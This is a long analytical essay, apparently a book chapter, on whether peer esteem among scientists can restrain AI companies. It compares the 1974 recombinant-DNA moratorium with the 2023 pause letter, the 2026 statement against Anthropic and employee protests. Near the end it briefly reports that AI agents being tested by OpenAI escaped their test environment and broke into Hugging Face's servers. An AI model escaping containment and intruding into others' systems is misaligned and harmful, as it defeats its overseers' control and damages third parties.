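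Industry's share of published AI research had started to shrink before DeepMind's rules became public. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had declined by 2024. Stanford HAI found 19 industry papers among the 100 most cited from 2022 and only six among those from 2024. Growth in university research could explain part of the decline at conferences, and citation counts for recent papers are still changing. But together with the fall in individual researchers' output, the figures suggest that companies were publishing less of their work.

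DeepMind's embargo was meant to keep an advantage over competitors, which makes it different from the physicists' silence of 1939, though the two may look alike. DeepMind could keep using a method while it withheld the paper, so the embargo slowed everyone else. A company with such a review process could also use it to withhold a result that seemed dangerous. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason applied, or to check a company's claim that it had stopped a line of research.

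### Movement in other directions

The migration has never been entirely one-way. Of the researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues saw leave universities, about 30% had left industry within five years. Miserocchi and colleagues found that company researchers who published were more likely than their colleagues to move to academia. Some researchers also work in both places. From 2017 to 2021, 11.5% of university AI researchers had a second job outside academia, up from 9.9% in earlier years, and the true figure is higher because the payroll records miss most consulting. Many academics therefore know people inside the companies or work there part of the week.

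Researchers also move between the companies. Nolan reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten AI companies in August 2026. Of the people who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Within a day of each other that June, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on protein structure, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. People who move are likely to take what their old company has learned to a competitor, even if nobody has published it, and they may also reveal what the company is working on.

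Some researchers leave to found their own companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, and three senior colleagues left to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led some of DeepMind's best-known work on game-playing programs, had already raised $1.1 billion for a London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. Most such firms will probably never train a frontier model. But investors will evidently give very large sums to a well-known researcher with no product, as they once did to Genentech. Anyone who disliked an agreement among the existing companies could therefore try to leave and start a company that wasn't bound by it.

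The best argument that the field still includes many developers comes from those who release open-weight models. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and usually alter it. In 2025, unrestricted release of weights was the second most common way to release a notable model, after paid access through the developer's servers. Uploads of models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. The gap in resources can also matter less than expected. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation, built OLMo 3.1 Think 32B with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than xAI's Grok 4, and got comparable results on several tests by choosing its training data carefully.

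Altering a finished model is much cheaper than training a new one at the frontier, so open weights add few companies to the short list. But they limit what the listed companies could achieve by stopping. If every frontier company suspended training tomorrow, universities, start-ups and individuals could keep improving the models they had already downloaded, and no developer could recall those copies.

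## Whether colleagues' opinion still disciplines scientists employed by companies

A biologist who broke the 1974 moratorium would have had to answer to colleagues who controlled credit, jobs and grants. Those colleagues don't control a company researcher's salary, and the employer decides which results anyone outside will see. Many company researchers still want other scientists' respect. Whether this can restrain them depends on how much respect they could lose and how likely anyone is to find out what they did. Sociologists and economists have studied both, mostly among biologists.

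### Recognition as the reward of science

In a 1942 essay on the norms of science, the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists give up almost all ownership of what they discover. Anyone may use a published finding, and the scientist keeps only the recognition for having found it. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), he used this idea to explain why even modest scientists had fought bitterly over who came first. Merton also thought fraud was rare in science because fellow experts checked the results, and he doubted that scientists were more honest than other people.

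In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why academic science gives recognition to whoever publishes a discovery first. A university cannot easily tell how hard a scientist is working or what a discovery will be worth. Rewarding the first to publish gives scientists a reason both to work hard and to reveal what they find. Commercial research rewards secrecy instead, because a company profits from knowledge that its competitors lack. Dasgupta and David located the difference between the two in these rules on disclosure and reward, since the same person could do the same experiment under either set.

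Merton believed that scientists absorb the norms of their profession and feel uneasy about breaking them, so a scientist who moves from a university to a company should still care what colleagues think. In Dasgupta and David's account, by contrast, the employer's rules matter more than the scientist's habits, so behaviour should change soon after the move.

Both could be right. The expected loss of peer esteem, E in the condition for holding back, is p × L, where p is the chance that colleagues find out and L is how much the researcher would lose from their disapproval. Suppose, with invented figures, that L is 50, breaking a rule would gain the researcher 20, and no grants are at stake. At a university where p is 0.9, the expected loss is 45, so the researcher obeys the rule. At a company where p is 0.1, the expected loss is 5, so the same researcher breaks it, despite caring just as much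 about colleagues' opinion. Disapproval deters this researcher only if p is above 0.4.

Evidence that company scientists value esteem therefore cannot settle the matter alone, since it concerns only L.

### Secrecy among university biologists

The best surveys of secrecy cover university scientists with company funding, who are halfway between the two systems. David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher at Harvard, led several of them. The first, in 1986, cast doubt on Rosenzweig's hope that patents would not make biologists secretive. His team surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 American universities. Among those working in biotechnology, 12% of the people with company funding said their university research had produced trade secrets, compared with 3% of the others. The funded group also published more, so company funding had not stopped them from taking part in academic life.

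*Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal et al., 1997) reports a survey of 3,394 life scientists at the 50 universities with the most NIH funding, of whom 2,167 replied. About 20% had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and about 9% had refused to share results with other university scientists. The odds of a delay were roughly a third higher for scientists with research relationships with companies, and about three times as high for those commercialising their own work. The larger effect fits Dasgupta and David, since a scientist with a product to sell has more reason for secrecy than one who receives a company grant.

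Some of the delays had nothing to do with companies, though. One reason the scientists gave was protecting their own lead over rivals. Merton's reward produces such secrecy too, because a scientist who wants to be first has good reason to keep quiet until the paper is ready.

For *Data Withholding in Academic Genetics* (2002), Eric Campbell, Blumenthal and others surveyed about 1,850 geneticists and other life scientists at 100 universities. They asked about requests for the data or materials behind published results, which scientists are supposed to share. Of the geneticists who had made such requests, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, and 28% of geneticists said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published work. Only 12% admitted refusing anyone. Either a few sought-after laboratories did most of the refusing, or respondents underreported their own refusals.

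Those who had refused mostly gave academic reasons. Eighty per cent mentioned the effort involved, 64% wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. Commercial reasons came up less often.

This evidence counts against an idealised view of universities. Sharing data is close to the centre of Merton's norms, and in these cases the colleague who had asked for the data always knew about the breach. But that colleague had little to gain from complaining publicly and might need a favour later. So even p, the chance of discovery, is a simplification, because a sanction also requires somebody willing to impose it.

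### What scientists will give up in order to publish

Scott Stern, the economist who studied the insulin race, later estimated how much salary scientists give up for the freedom to publish. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he collected the job offers that biologists with doctorates had received and noted whether each employer would let them publish. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists tend to be offered both high pay and freedom to publish, which hides the trade-off when salaries are compared across scientists. Jobs that allowed publishing paid roughly 20 to 25% less.

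His sample was small, and he could include only people with more than one offer. Scientists also accept the discount for reasons other than esteem, since publishing keeps them employable elsewhere and some enjoy taking part in open research. But his study is still the strongest evidence that L remains substantial in a company, because the scientists were weighing real offers.

Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann showed that doctoral students differ widely in how much they value publishing. In *A Taste for Science?* (2010), they surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Students who hoped for a company job cared less about publishing and independence than those who hoped for a university post, and more about pay and access to resources. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), they asked doctoral students how much extra a company would have to pay them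 to accept a job without publishing. Some wanted a large premium, while others would have given up publishing for very little. These answers were hypothetical, but the pattern is plausible, and it makes peer pressure a less reliable restraint because companies can hire the people who mind secrecy least.

In machine learning, the pay gap between industry and universities is also much wider than Stern's discount. Suppose a man earning the average industry salary in the Census figures values publishing at a quarter of his pay, as Stern's biologists did. An industry job with no publishing would then be worth about $118,000 to him, still well above the $93,000 average for men in universities. The comparison is rough because it applies an estimate from one field to another, and the people in the two groups differ. For the most sought-after researchers, whose pay runs to millions, an industry job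 without publishing would still be worth far more than a university one.

The study of conference submissions showed that academic reviewers' approval helps young researchers get company jobs. But reviewers judge whether a result is new and correct, which has little bearing on whether its author would withhold a dangerous one.

### Norms in machine learning

Researchers have studied the norms of machine learning less than those of biology. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), an early attempt, draws on interviews of about half an hour each with twelve researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain, some in universities and some in companies. The interviewees suggested one another, so they were hardly a representative sample. Those in industry described quite different motives and values depending on where they worked. Most interviewees agreed to talk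 only if their employer's name was left out. This is an ordinary precaution in interview research, but it is also consistent with researchers having to consider their employers as well as their peers before speaking.

Research also suggests that secrecy is more tempting in computer science than in biology, because computer scientists rely less on patents and licences to pass research from universities to companies. Genentech could publish a method after applying for a patent and still hope to profit from it. If a patent would give an AI company little protection, the company may do better to keep its method secret.

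Some company researchers have defended openness publicly. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued on social media with Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building rival models. LeCun insisted that research counts as science only if it is published in enough detail for others to check and reproduce. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) treats this as a near-perfect statement of Merton's norms from a man who had come to personify the industrialisation of AI. LeCun could deny that secretive companies were doing science, but this was a limited sanction because science was not what they were selling.

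Houssard wanted to know whether academics were adopting industry's habits. He took about 9,250 papers on computer vision, language processing, classifiers and the older field of expert systems from a database that links machine learning papers to their code. He reasoned that a paper and its code bring different kinds of credit. A paper earns citations, which universities and grant panels count, while well-kept code earns the respect of engineers who use it and may earn money for a company. An academic who treats code mainly as a means to a paper is still seeking academic credit.

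The two groups differed a good deal, and purely academic papers still made up most of the literature. Company researchers mostly appeared in mixed teams with academics. These teams leaned towards industry's questions and practices, and both their papers and their code did better than those of other teams. Academics are therefore still an audience for research, but much of the work they recognise is work that companies helped to shape. The data cannot show how company researchers treat their most valuable results, because any company paper with public code is one the employer allowed to be released. The two 2026 studies of researchers' careers fill more of this gap. They found that people publish far less after joining a company.

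In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences. Most favoured reviewing research for possible harms before publication, and a large majority thought the field should give safety a higher priority. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons. Only about one in six of those invited replied, and people who care about ethics were probably more likely to answer. Still, these views look like the beginnings of a norm that colleagues might enforce.

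The most esteemed work gives a different impression. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined the justifications given in 100 highly cited papers from the same two conferences. Performance, novelty and building on past work came up constantly. Fifteen per cent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Half the sample dates from 2008 and 2009, when there was less harm to discuss, and authors may leave their worries out of a technical paper. Even so, a young researcher who read these papers to learn what the field admires would have found little about caution.

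Inside companies, the colleagues whose opinion matters most may be immediate coworkers. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention because their companies were organised around launching products and rewarded things that could be measured. Peer pressure in these companies pushed people to launch, and raising an objection often meant taking a personal risk.

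### Credit for holding back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue text in convincing prose, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and disinformation. Many academics responded to this public restraint with scorn, accusing OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity and of preventing others from checking its work. Their criticism had some merit by the norms LeCun later set out, since nobody could reproduce a result without the model. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full one that November.

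Colleagues may esteem a scientist's results and restraint differently. They can judge a result by reading the paper, but to judge whether the scientist was right to withhold one, they need to know roughly what it was. The more dangerous the result, the less they can safely be told. Janet Mertz faced less suspicion in 1972 because the biologists around her understood exactly what her molecules might do, though others still got the credit for cloning.

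GPT-2 also provides some evidence for the other side. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that summer that he had built his own copy and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to staff at OpenAI and other researchers, partly because he came to think the company's attempt to establish a habit of caution deserved support. He had no employer or grant at stake, so this was persuasion among peers, of the kind Pollack had tried on Berg. But in August two young computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy, so Leahy's restraint had delayed a public release only briefly.

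Peer opinion influenced Leahy because he had told everyone what he was doing. Outsiders cannot persuade an employee working on an unannounced model at OpenAI or Google in the same way, because they see only the finished product. They can blame the company, but they usually cannot tell who made the decisions that worry them.

### The 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence criticism of the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has presented itself since its founding as unusually concerned with safety. The signatories accuse it of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the work of building better AI) while warning that such AI could escape human control. They add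 that it uses a reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, even though it has weakened its promises and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, organised the effort, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). On the day, the centre's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) described it as having joined the coalition, but its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), later described it as having led the effort.

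The signatories had little in common. They included:

- Judea Pearl, who won computing's Turing Award, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers;
- the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics;
- Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, both long-standing critics of the race to build superintelligence;
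- Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face;
- Connor Leahy, by now a full-time campaigner.

In *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (2026), Frank counts about 430 signatories by the evening of 19 November. Five days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks put the number above 1,000.

The 2026 list of eminent signatories is far longer than the eleven names on the 1974 letter, but it is weaker as a group of peers. None of the roughly 90 signatories named on the website at launch listed a current post at a frontier AI company. Igor Babuschkin had co-founded xAI and Gretchen Krueger had been a researcher at OpenAI, but both had left. Most of the others do not work on AI. The 1974 signatories included the people who had invented the method, and they were giving up their own experiments. Nobody gave up anything by signing in 2026, and a few signatories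 run AI businesses, which makes their criticism easier for Anthropic to discount.

According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety's announcement accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It also accused the company of removing promises to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on dangerous models, in February, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The last charge depends heavily on how one reads the bills. A month before the announcement, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the companies closely, examined a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had written. He thought it was stronger in some ways than a bill already under discussion and weaker in others. He was not convinced it would be better than no law, because it would have overridden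 so many state laws.

It is not clear whether Anthropic has answered the statement directly. It did answer a similar accusation in September, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the morning of the share sale, describing a "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it. He may have had the critics in mind, but the remark would have suited a share sale anyway.

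The sale went ahead and raised a record $81.3 billion for Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The valuation of $1.5 trillion was below the $2 trillion that some had expected, but Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, attributes the weaker mood to investors' worries about debt and a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia. Nobody can isolate the effect of one statement on that day's trading, and there is no sign that it was large.

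Investors were perhaps the wrong people to watch, because a moral verdict from scientists gives a fund manager little reason to sell. The sums at stake are also far larger than anything scientific colleagues can offer or take away. Inquisitr reports that Anthropic's seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. That implies an average stake of about $20 billion each, though the pledge is also a reason not to assume that money is all they care about. The statement could do more harm among researchers deciding where to work, since Anthropic recruits on its reputation for safety. Any such effect would take months to appear and would be hard to separate from the effect of pay.

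Caution can also damage a company's reputation. Anthropic's share filing warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company in 2026 has several audiences, some of which punish caution, whereas a biologist in 1974 had one main audience, which favoured the moratorium.

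If critics save their harshest words for the company that made promises, other companies may also conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. The signatories acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were in the same race, but said they had chosen Anthropic because it alone called itself a safety company. Outside reviewers had found worse conduct elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, gave failing marks that July to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

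The best reply is that a reputation for safety is worth earning only if a company can lose it. If Anthropic could keep the recruits and the public trust whatever it did, neither it nor a competitor would gain anything from real restraint. Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, leaves open whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. On this view, Anthropic's own warnings justify holding it to a higher standard. A regular index of all the companies would avoid some of the unfairness, and a company can at least see its rank change. In the July edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

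It is less clear how Anthropic could recover its good name. The biologists of 1974 listed two kinds of experiment, so anyone who wanted to stay in good standing knew what to avoid. The 2026 signatories called on people to reject the company's attempt to gain power, but they did not name any practice it should stop. They would have struggled to agree on one, since they included both the leaders of PauseAI, who want development halted, and Verdon, who wants it to go faster.

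## The 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause

In March 2023, more than three years before the statement against Anthropic, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, whose president is Max Tegmark, cited the biologists' pause before Asilomar as a precedent. No company appears to have stopped any work as a result.

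### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on all AI developers to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If developers could not arrange one quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

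The letter proposed that developers and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and that outsiders audit compliance. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and most AI research could continue. Although the letter addressed all AI labs, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that only "a very small pool of actors" could train the models in question.

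The letter also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important for the leading developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models, and it declared, "That point is now."

### Who signed

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and 31,810 by 2026, so most of them came in the first six weeks. The institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories in the first days. Some early names were false. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reports that Yann LeCun of Meta denied signing and said he disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute said people had added names maliciously after the letter leaked, and it tightened its checks.

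There is no reliable figure for the share of all signatories who worked at companies able to comply. But the Future of Life Institute published a list in May of 110 prominent signatories with their employers. Three were researchers at Google's DeepMind: Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. None gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta as an employer. That puts the share below 3%, while more than half of the 110 were academics. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy, who by then ran a start-up called Conjecture, did head AI companies, but neither company had a language model close to GPT-4. (In July 2026, by contrast, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement about being able to slow development, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

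For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses, including 21 interviews. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a pause. Signatories wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be careful. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The sample is small and the people who replied may be unusual, but they answered in April and May 2023, before anyone could know how the six months would end.

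### What the companies did

At an MIT event on 13 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time" (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*).

Other replies to the letter appear in Mollman (2023), *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the matter "sort of a collective action problem" and supposed that the letter was meant to start a conversation. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI start-up Cohere, thought the pause was "not plausibly implementable". Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, also opposed the pause because he expected the research to continue in China.

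In May the heads of the leading companies, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) pointed out that many of these people had not signed the March letter and that the new statement did not mention a pause. They said publicly that their technology might be catastrophic but did not commit to holding it back.

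Companies kept developing AI through the summer. Gizmodo (2023) listed a series of new models and features from Meta, which was also reportedly preparing a model to match OpenAI's best, and noted that OpenAI had given its model the ability to hear and see. Most of this did not breach the letter's terms, because the letter asked companies only to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, and they could still release weaker ones and add features. But Google probably did train a more powerful model during the proposed six-month pause. It announced in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests.

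OpenAI, however, may have met the letter's terms for part of the period without agreeing to them. This does not show that the letter delayed anything, because Altman rejected it in the same remarks and had a separate technical reason for waiting. He thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). One signatory, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, told Struckman and Kupiec he believed companies had slowed down, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

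### Elon Musk signs and starts a company

Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He set up a competitor, xAI, at about the time he signed. In a court filing against him, OpenAI (2025) says xAI was incorporated a few days before he backed the pause. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live report of the trial that followed in 2026, dates the incorporation to shortly after. He did not announce the company until 12 July, and OpenAI alleges that he spent the intervening months recruiting researchers to build a rival.

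OpenAI argued that the pause would have stalled it while everyone else caught up. OpenAI was suing Musk when it made this argument, so its account of his motives is that of a legal opponent. Musk had warned about AI for years, and he may have been sincere. He said in June 2023 that he had never thought anyone would agree to the pause but wanted his view on record. When OpenAI's lawyer asked at the trial why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI, Musk called the document "just an open, non-binding letter".

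Whatever Musk intended, OpenAI had identified a weakness in the request. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI at once, but a new company could have hired staff, bought chips and trained models for months without reaching it. The institute replied to a similar worry about other countries by saying that they could not catch up in six months. That may have been true of most developers, but Google claimed to have overtaken GPT-4 less than nine months after the letter, so OpenAI had reason to fear at least one competitor.

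### Compared with the letter of 1974

Nearly everyone who signed the 2023 letter was asking someone else to stop, whereas the biologists of 1974 offered to give up experiments they could have done themselves. A pause needed the consent of a few chief executives, and none of them signed. The three DeepMind researchers who signed could have refused to work on a larger model, but their employer could have given the work to others.

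The biologists had also described their two kinds of experiment in terms that any colleague could apply in the lab. The letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was much harder to apply. The institute suggested measuring power by the total computation used in a training run, but it set no threshold. Altman's complaint about missing detail was fair, but his company, OpenAI, had kept the figure for GPT-4 secret, so other companies could only estimate where a limit based on it would fall.

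Companies lost very little by ignoring the letter, because their money came from investors and customers who wanted better models, whereas a biologist who ignored the moratorium risked losing the respect of the people who awarded grants and posts. The signatories' disapproval also carried limited weight among developers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, said the letter's writers were "virtue signaling" and had damaged their credibility with the people they needed to persuade, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Hoffman had a commercial interest in the argument, as did everyone else whose consent a pause required.

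Checking compliance would have been difficult too. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not say who would verify it. An early version stated that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman denied this, and outsiders had only his word for it, but even the organisers seem to have misjudged what the best-known company was doing. Six months later, Tegmark suggested a partial remedy in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. Few companies make the specialised chips, and the buildings that house them are visible from space, so governments could require sellers to know their large customers. This would show who could train a very large model, but not whether they were doing so.

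### Why the companies did not pause

No pause followed partly because the people who could have halted the work did not sign, but they were free to sign, so their absence needs explaining as well. Tegmark blamed competition, telling The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted their work because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed, similarly thought that companies did not trust one another to stop. The institute supposed that the companies would themselves have liked a pause. If so, any of them could have publicly offered to stop if its competitors did too. None of the leading companies seems to have made such an offer in response to the letter, which suggests that at least some of them did not want a pause even on those terms.

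Another possibility is that the danger was too vague. Struckman and Kupiec found people worried about misinformation, unemployment, emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power, but a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. Critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what the models could do. Nobody had demonstrated the danger of recombinant DNA in 1974 either, but the biologists gave a specific account of how a particular experiment might cause harm. The 2023 letter raised questions about the loss of control of civilisation without explaining how the next training run could lead to it.

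Amodei gave a third explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, when he was arguing for a slowdown himself. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that 2023 models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By 2026, he thought, models were capable enough that researchers could learn a great deal from them about what could go wrong.

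This is a serious objection to pausing for the sake of technical research. The biologists had a project that only needed time, developing weakened bacteria, and AI researchers had nothing comparable. But the objection does not rule out pausing for the letter's other purpose, writing rules and setting up independent audits, because people could have started on both with the models of 2023. The institute conceded that its wider programme would take longer than six months, so the pause could only have been a beginning. Amodei also ran one of the companies that would have had to stop, so he has an interest in believing that carrying on was right.

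Competition probably mattered more than doubts about how to use a pause. Even a company that saw some value in pausing would have had to trust competitors whose training runs it could not inspect.

### The defence that it started a debate

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted people to be able to voice their worries about AI without being dismissed as scaremongers. He pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. Axios credited the letter with making deep fears about AI more respectable. It also noted that the White House had since obtained safety promises from companies and that Britain was preparing an international summit.

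The interviews with signatories support Tegmark's account of what people hoped for, but the institute had described its aims differently at the time. In FAQs published nine days after the letter's date, it said the "central hope" was that companies would pause and coordinate. The letter's effect on public debate is also hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would have alarmed politicians anyway. The letter probably helped, because it gave journalists and legislators a simple proposal to argue about. However, chief executives had little reason to treat it as a serious offer if its own supporters did not expect them to accept.

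The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, was published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence, rather than for voluntary restraint by companies. The prohibition has no six-month limit and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. By 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

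## What researchers can make their employers do

The three DeepMind researchers who signed the 2023 letter could not halt their employer's work. But AI companies depend on a small number of people who are hard to replace. Those people may be able to bargain for restraint they can no longer practise on their own, and staff at AI companies have been trying to do so since 2018.

### Staff protests before July 2026

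The first big success came at Google, which had agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards published principles that ruled out building weapons. The employees had made Google give up work it wanted, though the contract was tiny by Google's standards. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

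OpenAI's staff made a far more powerful threat in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within a week. The threat was credible because almost everyone joined it and Microsoft had the chips they would need to continue their work. But the employees used this leverage to restore a chief executive, and the board they defeated was the one body at OpenAI with the power to put safety ahead of profit. Many of them thought the board had behaved badly and explained nothing. They also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at $86 billion, might well have collapsed without Altman.

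Six months later, in May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, chose to give up his shares so that he could speak freely. After the terms became public, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

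In June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wanted companies to drop such agreements where they covered risks, let staff report concerns anonymously, and not punish people who went public when other routes had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They sought only permission to warn people, a more modest aim than making a company hold something back.

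In February 2026 more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter of solidarity with their competitor Anthropic, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on military uses of AI, and Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories seem to have learned from Google's withdrawal from Maven in 2018, which just left the work to others, and they asked competing companies to refuse the same thing at the same time.

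### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Later that month employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that soon had 1,171 signatures. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

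The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the signatories did not ask anyone to hold back yet, and they named no speed, threshold or date. They also made no promises about their own conduct, such as to refuse to work on a particular model or to leave if an employer went ahead with one.

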